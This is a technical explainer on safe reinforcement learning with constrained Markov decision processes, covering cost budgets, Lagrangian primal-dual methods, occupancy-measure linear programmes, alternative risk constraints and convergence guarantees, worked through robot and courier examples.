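# Safe reinforcement learning with constrained Markov decision processes, and its dependence on accurate cost estimates

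## Reinforcement learning, value functions and learned critics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the goal of safe reinforcement learning as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints, both during training and after deployment. At every step, the environment returns a reward and a cost, which is a number that records harm or risk. Designers usually express a safety constraint by choosing a budget that the expected total cost must not exceed.

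In Safety Gym, for example, a simulated robot must drive to a marked circle on the floor, and the goal moves elsewhere as soon as the robot arrives. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced this set of test environments in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Other circles are hazards, which the robot can drive through. Moving towards the goal earns reward, and every step inside a hazard gives a cost of 1. An episode, meaning one run from start to reset, lasts 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25 per episode, so the robot may on average spend up to 2.5% of its steps in a hazard. The layout changes at random before each episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe path.

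The robot has to drive to find out how many unsafe steps a given way of driving will produce. An agent in this position must respect a limit on harm while still learning how much harm its behaviour causes. In simulation, unsafe steps do no real harm. Ray and colleagues trained the simpler robots for ten million steps, and a run that exactly met the budget throughout would still contain 250,000 unsafe ones. But they expect some training to move into the real world, because good simulators will be hard to build for problems that centre on people or on very complex systems.

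### States, returns and values

At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action. For the robot, the state is its position and speed and the locations of the goal and the hazards, and the action is how hard to turn and how hard to drive forward. The environment then returns a reward, a cost and the next state. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, this is a Markov decision process. In practice, a robot has only sensor readings, and much of the work in this field treats them as the full state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s.

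The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it favours quick success. One can also read it as an assumption that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, which for γ = 0.99 gives an average length of about 100 steps. If costs are discounted at this rate, a hazard 500 steps ahead has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, less than 0.01, so harm late in a long episode adds very little to the sum. The budget of 25 in Safety Gym applies to the undiscounted sum of costs.

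The return of a single episode depends partly on chance, so the value function V(s) gives the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows policy π. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s, whether or not π would select it, and follows π afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better action a is than the policy's average choice in that state. All three functions change when π changes. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines the same functions for cost by replacing the reward with the cost. These are written Vᶜ, Qᶜ and Aᶜ, and higher values are worse.

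The return from now is the reward now plus γ times the return from the next step. Taking averages on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the expectation over the policy's random choice of action and the random next state. The equation for cost has the same form, Vᶜ(s) = E[ c + γVᶜ(s′) ].

Suppose the robot stands at the edge of a hazard with the goal on the far side. Its policy drives straight across with probability 0.2 and goes round with probability 0.8. Crossing costs 1 at this step and leads to a state inside the hazard with a cost value of 4. Going round costs nothing at this step and leads to a state with a cost value of 2. With γ = 0.99:

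Qᶜ(s, cross) = 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96

Qᶜ(s, go round) = 0 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.98

Vᶜ(s) = 0.2 × 4.96 + 0.8 × 1.98 ≈ 2.58

The cost advantage is therefore about 2.38 for crossing and about −0.60 for going round. This kind of calculation, which computes a state's value from the values of the next states, is called a backup. Repeated backups over all states converge on the true value function if the transition probabilities are known and there are few enough states to list.

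### Learning the values from experience

For most robots neither condition holds. The agent knows only the transitions it has experienced, and there are far too many states to list in a table. The simulated humanoid of Achiam and colleagues has a state of 102 numbers. Dividing the range of each number in two would give a table with 2¹⁰² entries, about 5 × 10³⁰. Function approximation replaces the table with a model with adjustable parameters, now usually a neural network, that takes a state as input and outputs an estimated value. What the network learns in one state carries over to similar ones. This makes learning feasible, but it also means that the network outputs a value for states quite unlike any the agent has visited.

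Actor-critic methods train a policy, called the actor, alongside an estimated value function, called the critic. *A Survey of Optimization Methods from a Machine Learning Perspective* (2019) describes the critic as solving a prediction problem and the actor as solving a control problem. After the agent acts for a while, one update fits the critic to the rewards received, and another shifts the actor's probabilities towards actions with a positive estimated advantage. Changing the policy also changes its value function, so the critic never has a fixed target to learn.

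The critic can be trained on the return that the agent actually observed by the end of the episode. This target is correct on average but noisy, since it may include a thousand steps of chance. Bootstrapping removes the need to wait for the episode to end. It applies the Bellman equation to a single observed step and uses r + γV̂(s′) as the target, where V̂ is the critic's current estimate. If a cost critic outputs 2 for the robot at the edge of the hazard, the robot crosses, and the critic outputs 4 for the next state, the target is 4.96 and the error is 2.96. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves from 2 to about 2.30. Over many visits, in most of which the robot goes around the hazard, it would settle near 2.58 if the estimates for the next states were right. But any error in those estimates, such as the 4 here, goes into the target. A later section explains how this affects cost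 estimates.

Methods also differ in which experience they learn from. On-policy methods use only steps taken by the current policy and discard them after the update. The algorithms that Ray and colleagues tested are on-policy, and each batch for the simpler robots took 30,000 steps, or thirty full episodes. Off-policy methods also learn from the steps of earlier policies. They sample training data from a replay buffer, which stores the state, action, reward, cost and next state for each step. Old records stay usable because the environment's response to an action does not depend on which policy chose it. Only the estimate of later rewards or costs has to match the current policy, and the critic provides it by evaluating Q at the next state for an action drawn from that policy.

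Off-policy learning extracts more from each step, which matters for safety as well as efficiency when steps can do harm. Ray and colleagues point out that standard methods with neither a replay buffer nor a learned model of the environment must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) warns that once experiences selected for reward alone have replaced most of the others in the replay buffer, the updates favor only reward, and the policy may break its constraint.

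### Why keep the cost apart from the reward

Instead of using a separate cost signal, an engineer could subtract a fixed penalty w from the reward r for each unit of cost c and train the robot on r − w·c with any ordinary algorithm. Whether the robot then behaves safely depends on w.

Suppose that, for the robot at the edge of the hazard, crossing has a reward value of 10 and going round has a value of 8, because the detour takes time. Crossing is better if 10 − 4.96w is greater than 8 − 1.98w, that is, if w is below about 0.67. Above that threshold, going round is better. Nobody knows the threshold in advance, because all four values in the comparison come from the training that w should steer. The threshold also changes as the robot learns. If the robot gets better at reaching goals and the reward gap between the two routes grows from 2 to 4, the threshold doubles to about 1.34.

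Experiments show the same sensitivity. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on a task that rewards running in a wide circle, with a safe region narrower than the circle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred very high costs, while with a coefficient of 5 it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) reports that robots which reach higher rewards need a larger coefficient before they satisfy the constraint. Since reward rises during training, the paper suggests, a coefficient large enough for the end may outweigh the reward at the start, and the agent may then settle early on a poor policy that only avoids cost. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* compared coefficients up to 100 on five control tasks and found none that suited all five. Coefficients of 0.1 or less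 often gave more reward and more violation, while those of 1 or more usually gave less of both. Each of these papers proposes an alternative to the fixed penalty, so the researchers had some interest in seeing it fail, but their results agree with one another and are unsurprising given the arithmetic of the hazard.

A more refined penalty is zero until the expected cost exceeds the budget, and then grows with the overrun. However, *CSPO* (2026) explains that a smooth penalty, such as the square of the overrun, generally reproduces the constrained solution only as its coefficient grows without limit. Close to the budget, the square of a small overrun is almost zero. Some penalties with a kink at the budget work with a finite coefficient, but only under further conditions. In practice the coefficients tend to be large or specific to the problem, and large ones make the training signal noisier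 and can make the agent overcautious.

With a budget, the designer specifies the outcome and lets the training procedure set the penalty weight. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the test environments, describes a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, reckless driving can be profitable. Under a budget, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises or lowers the fine until the car meets it. An engineer can defend a collision rate to a regulator much more easily than an exchange rate between a pedestrian's life and battery efficiency, the example *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses to show how difficult it is to tune a single reward.

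Ray and colleagues give further reasons for using constraints. A fixed trade-off between reward and cost does not account for a requirement to stay safe during training, even if the final policy is safe. Below some level of cost, further reductions also tend not to make the system usefully safer, and a budget can be set at that level. They also conjecture that a cost function that penalizes striking people would transfer from one job to the next, while a reward function for assembling one product would not. This is plausible, but they ran no transfer experiment to test it.

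Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that someone still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it can produce an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward can. The objection seems right as far as it goes, but they answer that the techniques for learning reward functions from human data can also learn cost functions. Choosing the budget also takes judgement. Safety Gym supplies the costs but leaves the budget to its users, and the experiments used a budget of 25 for every robot and task, which looks more like a benchmark convention than a considered tolerance for harm. Even so, a budget is easier to check than a penalty weight, because one can read the figure and ask whether that much harm is acceptable, whereas the effect of a weight becomes clear only after training. Keeping the cost separate from the reward remains common practice, and *CRAX* (2026), a recent benchmark,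 does so in every task.

With a fixed penalty, a single critic for r − w·c is enough, and only the differences between its outputs matter for choosing between actions. A budget requires more of the estimates because the agent must compare an actual amount of cost with the limit of 25. For a policy that has already run, it can estimate that amount by adding up the costs of finished episodes. For an action or policy it has not yet tried, it needs a prediction, so many methods train a second network, the cost critic, to estimate Vᶜ or Qᶜ from the same limited experience. If the critic estimates a cost of 20 for a new policy whose true expected cost is 30, the policy is accepted as safe even though it exceeds the budget.

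## The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with one or more cost functions and a budget for each. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 monograph, and Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, follow his definition. The model has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities, reward r and discount factor γ, and a distribution μ from which the environment draws the starting state. It adds a cost function c and a budget d. For a policy π, the expected return J(π) and the expected cumulative cost Jᶜ(π) are the averages of V(s) and Vᶜ(s) over the starting states. A policy is feasible if Jᶜ(π) ≤ d, and the feasible set consists of all such policies. If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost function and budget, and a feasible policy must meet them all.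 The problem is to find the policy in the feasible set with the highest return:

maximise J(π) subject to Jᶜ(π) ≤ d

Some authors drop the discount and sum rewards and costs over an episode of fixed length. The budget has to match this choice. In Safety Gym, 25 unsafe steps spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode give a discounted cost of about 2.5 when γ = 0.99, so a budget of 25 would be about ten times as lenient for discounted costs as for undiscounted ones.

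### A courier with two routes

Suppose a courier makes one choice per episode. The fast route pays 10 and costs 1, the slow route pays 6 and costs 0, and the budget is 0.25. If the courier takes the fast route with probability p, then:

J = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

Jᶜ = p

The return rises with p, and the budget requires p ≤ 0.25, so the best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time and earns 7 on average. A courier who always took the same route would have to take the slow one and earn 6, because always taking the fast route incurs a cost of 1, which is over budget. Randomising earns 1 more per episode because it lets the courier use a budget that is too small to allow the fast route every time.

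An ordinary Markov decision process never requires a randomized policy, because some deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, is at least as good as every other policy. An agent that knows the dynamics can find it by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each state separately. Efroni and colleagues point out that this procedure can fail under a budget. Whether the agent can take a risk in one state without exceeding the budget depends on the cost it incurs in all the others, including states it reaches only in other episodes.

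The best policy can also depend on where episodes begin. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. Moving from left to right adds 1 to the return but takes 1 from a second total, which must average at least 0. Staying on the left adds nothing to either, and staying on the right adds 1 to both. If every episode starts on the left, the agent can never move without breaking the constraint. If 40% of episodes start on the right, they raise the second total's average enough for the agent to move in up to two thirds of the others. That policy breaks the constraint if all episodes start on the left. A policy that meets its constraint in training can therefore break it in use even if only the mix of starting states changes.

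### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

If the agent knows the transition probabilities and the states are few enough to list, a linear programme can solve a CMDP exactly. A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of variables under constraints that are also weighted sums. The action probabilities π(a|s) do not suit this form as variables, because changing them in one state changes how often the agent visits the others, and so the return is not linear in them. The occupancy measure avoids the difficulty. It is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s:

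ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The return and the cost are then simple sums over all pairs of states and actions:

J = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

Jᶜ = Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a)

Not every set of non-negative numbers ρ corresponds to a policy. The discounted visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from all states:

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′)

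where the sum on the right runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The linear programme maximises J over all ρ ≥ 0 that satisfy this equation in every state and keep Jᶜ within the budget. To recover the policy, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains, one divides ρ(s, a) by the total for state s. In states with a total of zero any action will do, since the policy never reaches them.

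The courier problem has one state and one step, so the two occupancies are the probabilities of the two routes. They add up to 1, so the possible policies form a line segment from "always slow" to "always fast". The budget limit falls a quarter of the way along the segment, and the optimal policy is at that point, taking the fast route with probability 1/4.

Larger problems have the same geometry in more dimensions. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, describe the set of possible occupancy measures as a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the deterministic policies. A linear objective always has an optimum at a corner, so problems without budgets have deterministic solutions. A budget cuts through the polytope and can create new corners partway along an edge, where two deterministic policies mix. With K budgets, some optimal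 policy is a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies, which can be ordered so that each differs from the next in a single state. With one budget, some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions.

The linear programme takes only averages into account. Suppose an episode is a day of 100 deliveries with a budget of 25. One courier chooses a route afresh for each delivery, taking the fast one with probability 0.25, and the day's cost is usually between 16 and 34. Another chooses once each morning, taking the fast route all day with probability 0.25, so the cost is 100 on a quarter of days and 0 on the rest. Without discounting, both have the same occupancies, return and expected cost, so the constraint allows both.

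### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Few problems of practical interest are small enough for the linear programme. Most algorithms for large ones start from the Lagrangian, which moves the constraint into the objective with a weight λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ( Jᶜ(π) − d )

For a fixed λ, maximising L over policies is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc, because the term λd is the same for every policy. Let g(λ) be the maximum. Every g(λ) is an upper bound on the constrained optimum J\*, because a feasible policy's expected cost is at most d, which makes L at least J. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises this bound.

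For the courier:

L = 6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.25) = 6 + 0.25λ + (4 − λ)p

If λ is below 4, the maximum is at p = 1, and g(λ) = 10 − 0.75λ. If λ is above 4, it is at p = 0, and g(λ) = 6 + 0.25λ. The first expression falls as λ grows and the second rises, so the lowest upper bound is at λ = 4, where both equal 7. The best feasible policy also earns 7. This equality between the lowest upper bound and the constrained optimum is called strong duality, or a zero duality gap.

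The multiplier also gives the extra reward per unit of added budget. Raising the budget from 0.25 to 0.26 would let the courier take the fast route 1% more often and earn 0.04 more, or 4 per unit of cost.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses that CMDPs have a zero duality gap even though the return is not concave in the policy, and strong duality usually requires a concave objective. In finite problems, the gap is zero because the problem is a linear programme in the occupancy measure, and linear programmes have no gap if they have a solution. Altman proved the same result for a wider class of problems, under certain conditions, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*. A neural network cannot represent every policy, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) shows that the result holds approximately if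 the network is flexible enough. The paper adds that this does not guarantee the problem can be solved in practice.

The result also requires a single set of dynamics. A designer might instead require the policy to meet its budget under the worst of several possible models of the environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs such a problem with a duality gap that vanishes when there is only one possible model. Different policies can have different worst models, so the worst-case cost is no longer linear in one occupancy measure. Uncertainty about the environment can therefore undermine both the theory behind the multiplier and the estimates used to set it.

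Many theorems about CMDPs assume the Slater condition, which requires some policy to be strictly within the budget. The slow route satisfies it for the courier, with 0.25 to spare. The condition limits how large the multiplier can be. If a policy π₀ has some slack, then strong duality gives J\* ≥ J(π₀) + λ\*( d − Jᶜ(π₀) ), where λ\* is the optimal multiplier, and so:

λ\* ≤ ( J\* − J(π₀) ) / ( d − Jᶜ(π₀) )

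For the courier, this bound is (7 − 6)/0.25 = 4, which happens to be exact. With a slack of 0.01 and the same difference in return, it would be 100. If the budget were 0, no policy would have any slack, and every λ of 4 or more would solve the dual problem. There would still be no duality gap, but an algorithm searching for the multiplier would have no upper limit on the values to search.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on r − λ\*c may not solve the constrained problem, even when λ\* is known. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the contrary argument "seriously flawed", and the courier example shows why. At λ = 4 the fast route is worth 10 − 4 = 6, the same as the slow one, so every p gives the same value of L. Always taking the fast route therefore maximises the Lagrangian, but its cost is four times the budget. At λ = 3.9 the courier always takes the fast route, and at λ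 = 4.1 never does. No fixed penalty makes p = 0.25 the only optimal choice, which is a stronger objection to fixed penalties than the difficulty of tuning them. An algorithm that adjusts λ during training also has to deal with this tie between policies, as the next section explains.

### What an expected-cost budget guarantees

A feasible policy keeps the average cost within the budget if it runs unchanged for very many episodes whose starting states are drawn from μ. The constraint does not limit the cost of a single episode or the average cost from a particular starting state.

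If costs are never negative, keeping the average cost per episode within a budget d puts a weak limit on how often bad episodes occur. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an episode costs k or more is at most d/k. With a budget of 25, at most 25% of episodes can cost 100 or more, and at most 2.5% can cost 1,000 or more.

Two robots in Safety Gym can meet the same cost budget while behaving very differently. The steady robot spends exactly 25 steps in a hazard in every episode. The erratic robot avoids hazards completely in 97.5% of episodes, but in the other 2.5% it gets stuck in one for all 1,000 steps. Both have a mean cost of 25, which meets the budget, but other constraints distinguish them. In the table, C is the undiscounted cost of one episode, and the thresholds are illustrative.

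| Constraint | Condition | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ 25 | 25, met | 25, met |
| Chance constraint on cost | P(C > 25) ≤ 0.01 | 0, met | 0.025, broken |
| Conditional value at risk | mean of C over the worst 5% of episodes ≤ 25 | 25, met | 500, broken |
| Almost-sure constraint | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | met | broken |
| Chance constraint on states | P(ever entering a hazard) ≤ 0.05 | 1, broken | 0.025, met |
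| Limit on each state | no step in a hazard | broken | broken |

A chance constraint limits how often the cost exceeds a threshold, but not by how much. If the allowed probability were 0.05 instead of the table's 0.01, the erratic robot would pass, while a robot that spent 26 steps in a hazard in every tenth episode would fail. Conditional value at risk accounts for the size of the excess by averaging the cost over the worst cases. For the erratic robot, half of the worst 5% of episodes cost 1,000 and the other half cost nothing, so the average is 500.

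The constraints cannot simply be ranked from lenient to strict. If the hazard is a puddle that slowly wears out the robot's motors, the steady robot is preferable because its wear is predictable. At a cliff edge, one entry may be as bad as a thousand, so the erratic robot is far safer. Because a cost between 0 and 1,000 does not show which kind of harm it stands for, an engineer has to know this before choosing a constraint.

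Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations and relate some of them mathematically. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so any policy that keeps this number within a budget of 0.05 also satisfies the chance constraint on states in the table. The reverse does not hold. The erratic robot satisfies the chance constraint, with a probability of 0.025, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 25, far over the budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a suitable cumulative constraint can imply a probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent. For the courier, the two constraints are equivalent because each episode has a cost of either 0 or 1, which makes the expected cost equal to the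 probability of a fast trip.

Limits on individual steps can also vary over time, as a speed limit does along a road. Wachi and colleagues use such a varying limit to rewrite an almost-sure limit on an episode's total cost. The limit at each step is the budget remaining in the episode, and the agent never takes an action whose cost exceeds it. The agent cannot check an expected-cost budget this way, because a high-cost episode may be acceptable if other episodes are low-cost, and it cannot see those episodes while it acts. It needs a prediction of average cost. Wachi and colleagues add that the almost-sure formulations usually give more safety and less reward. For the courier, an almost-sure limit of 0.25 rules out the fast route altogether and reduces the return from 7 to 6.

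Even the average is hard to check when the harm is rare and large. Ray and colleagues used batches of thirty episodes for the simpler robots. The erratic robot would have no bad episodes in about 47% of such batches (0.975³⁰ ≈ 0.47), so its measured cost would be zero even though its true cost is exactly at the budget.

### How hard the variants are to solve

When the dynamics are known, the discount factor is common and policies may randomise, the linear programme solves the expected-cost problem in polynomial time, so the running time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. Most of the alternatives are NP-hard. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

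Constrained MDPs become hard to solve when policies can't randomise. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions good reasons to forbid randomisation, such as accountability and the need to explain decisions, for example in autonomous driving. The post proves hardness with the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a tour along one-way roads can visit every town exactly once and return home. Towns become states, roads become actions, and leaving home gives a reward of 1. A deterministic policy that follows a tour of N towns has a discounted return of 1/(1 − γᴺ). Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, force the discounted return to equal this value, which only a tour can achieve. Deciding whether any deterministic policy is feasible is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a tour exists.

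*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025, International Conference on Machine Learning) summarises several hardness results. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with one constraint. Under chance, almost-sure or anytime constraints, finding the best policy is NP-hard even if the policy may randomise. Anytime constraints limit the running total cost at every step, and they differ from limits on the final total only when some costs are negative, as when a vehicle refuels.

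*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), however, found efficient algorithms that reach the optimal return if the running total of costs may exceed the budget by a small amount ε. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gave an approximation scheme for deterministic policies under a single expected-cost, almost-sure or anytime constraint. The 2025 paper extends such results to several constraints of different types at once, and to chance constraints, which had lacked even an approximate polynomial-time algorithm for over a decade. Its algorithm finds a policy that achieves at least the return of the best feasible one and exceeds the budget by at most ε. For chance constraints, the ε allowance applies to both the cost threshold and the permitted probability of exceeding it.

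The algorithm turns one constraint on the whole episode into a rule for each step. The agent has a budget for the remaining steps, and when it chooses an action, it also decides how much budget to assign to each possible next state. For an expected-cost constraint, the immediate cost plus the probability-weighted average of the assigned budgets must not exceed the current budget. For example, if the current budget is 0.25, the immediate cost is zero and two next states are equally likely, the agent could assign 0.5 to one and zero to the other. Finding the best split is itself NP-hard, so the algorithm rounds budgets and partial costs up to points on a grid, with a total rounding error of at most ε.

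The guarantee holds only if the dynamics are known, the costs are not too large and the number of constraints is fixed. Hardness results rule out a better guarantee of this type unless P = NP. The algorithm runs in polynomial time but is not necessarily fast. With one constraint, the bound on its running time grows with the seventh power of the episode length and the sixth power of the number of states. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the first factor alone is 10²¹. McMahan also tried a version with function approximation on the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. It was the fastest method in the comparison but the worst at respecting the limit.

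### Three claims about safety

Papers in this field use "safe" to mean quite different things, and the courier example helps to separate them. Suppose training starts with p = 0.5 and ends with p = 0.25. The final policy is feasible, but the earlier ones were not, because p was above 0.25 and the courier took too many fast trips while learning. Even after training, one episode in four costs 1, which is four times the budget, while the other three cost 0.

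These claims are not interchangeable. If an agent trains in a simulator, only its final policy needs to be feasible. If a robot learns on a real street, every policy it uses during training must be feasible. If even a single accident is unacceptable, keeping the expected cost within the limit is not enough, and the cost of each episode must stay within it. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines the last two requirements by studying constraints that must hold with probability 1 throughout training.

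Claims about training also depend on how one adds up the violations. Suppose the courier alternates between p = 0 and p = 0.5 for 1,000 episodes. The expected cost is 0.25 below the budget in half of them and 0.25 above it in the other half. The signed sum is zero, although the 500 overruns add up to 125. Efroni and colleagues proved bounds on the sum of the overruns alone for their linear programming methods. For their Lagrange multiplier methods, they could bound only the signed sum, in which cautious episodes offset dangerous ones, and they left open whether a stronger result is possible. The difference matters if violations cause real harm, because a later safe episode does not undo it.

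Wachi and colleagues list the theoretical guarantees of published algorithms. Among methods that learn by interacting with their environment under an expected-cost budget, they mark only DOPE as safe during training. Several others are guaranteed safe only after convergence, and many of the most widely used, including Constrained Policy Optimization and the standard Lagrangian methods, are listed with neither guarantee. Algorithms that learn entirely from stored data count as safe during training because they take no actions, but their policies still have to act once deployed.

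## Methods that turn the constraint into an adjustable penalty

At λ = 4, the courier's two routes are worth the same after the penalty, but an agent that is still learning does not know this value of λ. Primal-dual methods search for the policy and the multiplier λ together, alternating between improving the policy (the primal variable) at the current λ and adjusting λ (the dual variable) based on the current policy's cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation.

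### One round of the loop

1. The agent runs the current policy and records the rewards and costs.
2. It fits the reward critic and the cost critic to this experience.
3. It improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost.
4. It moves λ by the gap between the estimated cost Ĵᶜ and the budget, multiplied by a step size η, and replaces any negative result with 0:

λ ← max(0, λ + η( Ĵᶜ − d ))

Algorithms differ in the order of these steps and in how they obtain Ĵᶜ.

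In step 3, many of these methods weight actions by a combined advantage, A(s, a) − λAᶜ(s, a). The robot at the edge of the hazard crosses with probability 0.2. The reward values are 10 for crossing and 8 for going round, so the reward advantages are 1.6 and −0.4. The cost advantage of crossing is about 2.38. With λ = 0.5, the combined advantage of crossing is 1.6 − 1.19 = 0.41, and the update makes crossing more likely. With λ = 1, it is −0.78, and the update makes crossing less likely. The sign changes at λ ≈ 0.67, the same threshold as for a fixed penalty, but here the algorithm can raise λ past it when the robot's costs are too high.

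Step 4 changes λ gradually, even though the best λ for a fixed policy is easy to work out. Because the Lagrangian is linear in λ, the best value is the largest permitted if the cost is over budget and 0 if it is under. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) call this a "bang-bang" response and propose an update that avoids it. With a bang-bang multiplier, the courier would alternate between the fast route at λ = 0 and the slow route at the maximum, and the average cost would be 0.5, twice the budget.

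### Violations without any estimation error

Suppose the courier knows the costs exactly, starts with λ = 0, uses a step size of 1 and always takes the route with the higher penalised reward. The penalised reward is 10 − λ for the fast route and 6 for the slow one. Each fast trip costs 0.75 more than the budget, so it raises λ by 0.75. The courier therefore keeps taking the fast route until λ passes 4, which happens after the sixth trip, when λ reaches 4.5. By then the courier has exceeded the budget by a total of 4.5, even though every cost estimate was correct.

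Each slow trip then lowers λ by 0.25. If the courier takes the slow route when the two are tied, λ falls to 3.75 after three slow trips, and the fast route is better again. One fast trip raises λ back to 4.5, and the cycle repeats forever. The average cost over a cycle is exactly 0.25, but the courier never uses the policy that takes the fast route with probability 0.25. To get that policy, one would have to pick a trip from the cycle at random and use its route.

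A smaller step size makes the first phase longer. With η = 0.1, the courier takes 54 fast trips before λ passes 4. With η = 10, one fast trip is enough, but λ then swings between 2.5 and 10. Starting from a high λ would avoid the early violations, but *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the open-source safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, warns that a large initial multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, and small ones to violations.

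A neural network usually cannot switch from one route to the other in a single update, which makes the lag worse. Suppose the courier starts with even odds, and each round multiplies the odds of the fast route by e^(4−λ) while λ moves as before. λ passes 4 in the seventh round, but by then the odds are so high that the probability of the fast route stays above 0.98 until round 13, and λ climbs to about 9.4. Since λ can fall by at most 0.25 per round, the courier then takes the slow route almost every time for more than twenty rounds and earns less than the budget would allow.

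*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports that its controller at first followed demand closely but broke its temperature constraints. It began to stay within them as the multipliers grew.

### What the convergence results assume

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO) proves that its version of the loop converges to a feasible policy under two main assumptions. One is that the critic learns faster than the policy, and the policy faster than the multiplier, so that the slower processes are effectively fixed relative to the faster ones. The ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's must shrink towards zero.

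The other assumption is that gradient descent on the discounted cost can converge only to feasible policies. For a robot with a limit on average torque, applying no torque is feasible, and the paper argues that it is enough for gradient descent to be able to reach this policy from any starting point. If the assumption fails, the algorithm may converge to a policy that exceeds the budget. Even if it holds, the theorem does not guarantee the best feasible policy.

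The speed assumption conflicts with safety during training. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out that if the multiplier moves more slowly than the policy, many policies that violate the constraint may run before the penalty takes full effect. The courier's 54 fast trips at η = 0.1 are an example.

In RCPO's own experiments, six simulated robots trained for a million steps each, with λ starting at 0 and a limit of 25% on average torque. Final average torque ranged from 15.2% to 26.7%, and three of the six robots slightly exceeded the limit.

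In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that their algorithm, NPG-PD, converges to the best feasible return, and they give a rate. NPG-PD updates the policy with the natural policy gradient, which accounts for how a change in parameters alters the action probabilities. When the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every state, the update multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its combined advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The courier's odds in the gradual example changed by this rule.

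For their main theorem, Ding and colleagues assume that the Slater condition holds with a known slack ξ and that the agent can evaluate every policy exactly. After T rounds, the average shortfall in return is at most

7 / ( (1 − γ)² √T )

and a similar bound with a different constant applies to the average violation. Neither depends on the number of states. The factor in γ can be very large, though. If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return can be at most 100, and the bound guarantees an average shortfall of 1 only after 4.9 billion rounds. Real runs may converge much faster than this worst case, but the theorem does not establish that they do.

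Both bounds apply to averages over rounds, so the courier's endless cycle would satisfy them even though every fourth round exceeds the budget. When the policy class cannot represent every policy, as with a small network, Ding and colleagues add an error term that more rounds do not remove. When the method evaluates policies from sampled trajectories instead of exactly, the number of trajectories it needs grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the tolerated error, so halving ε takes 16 times as many.

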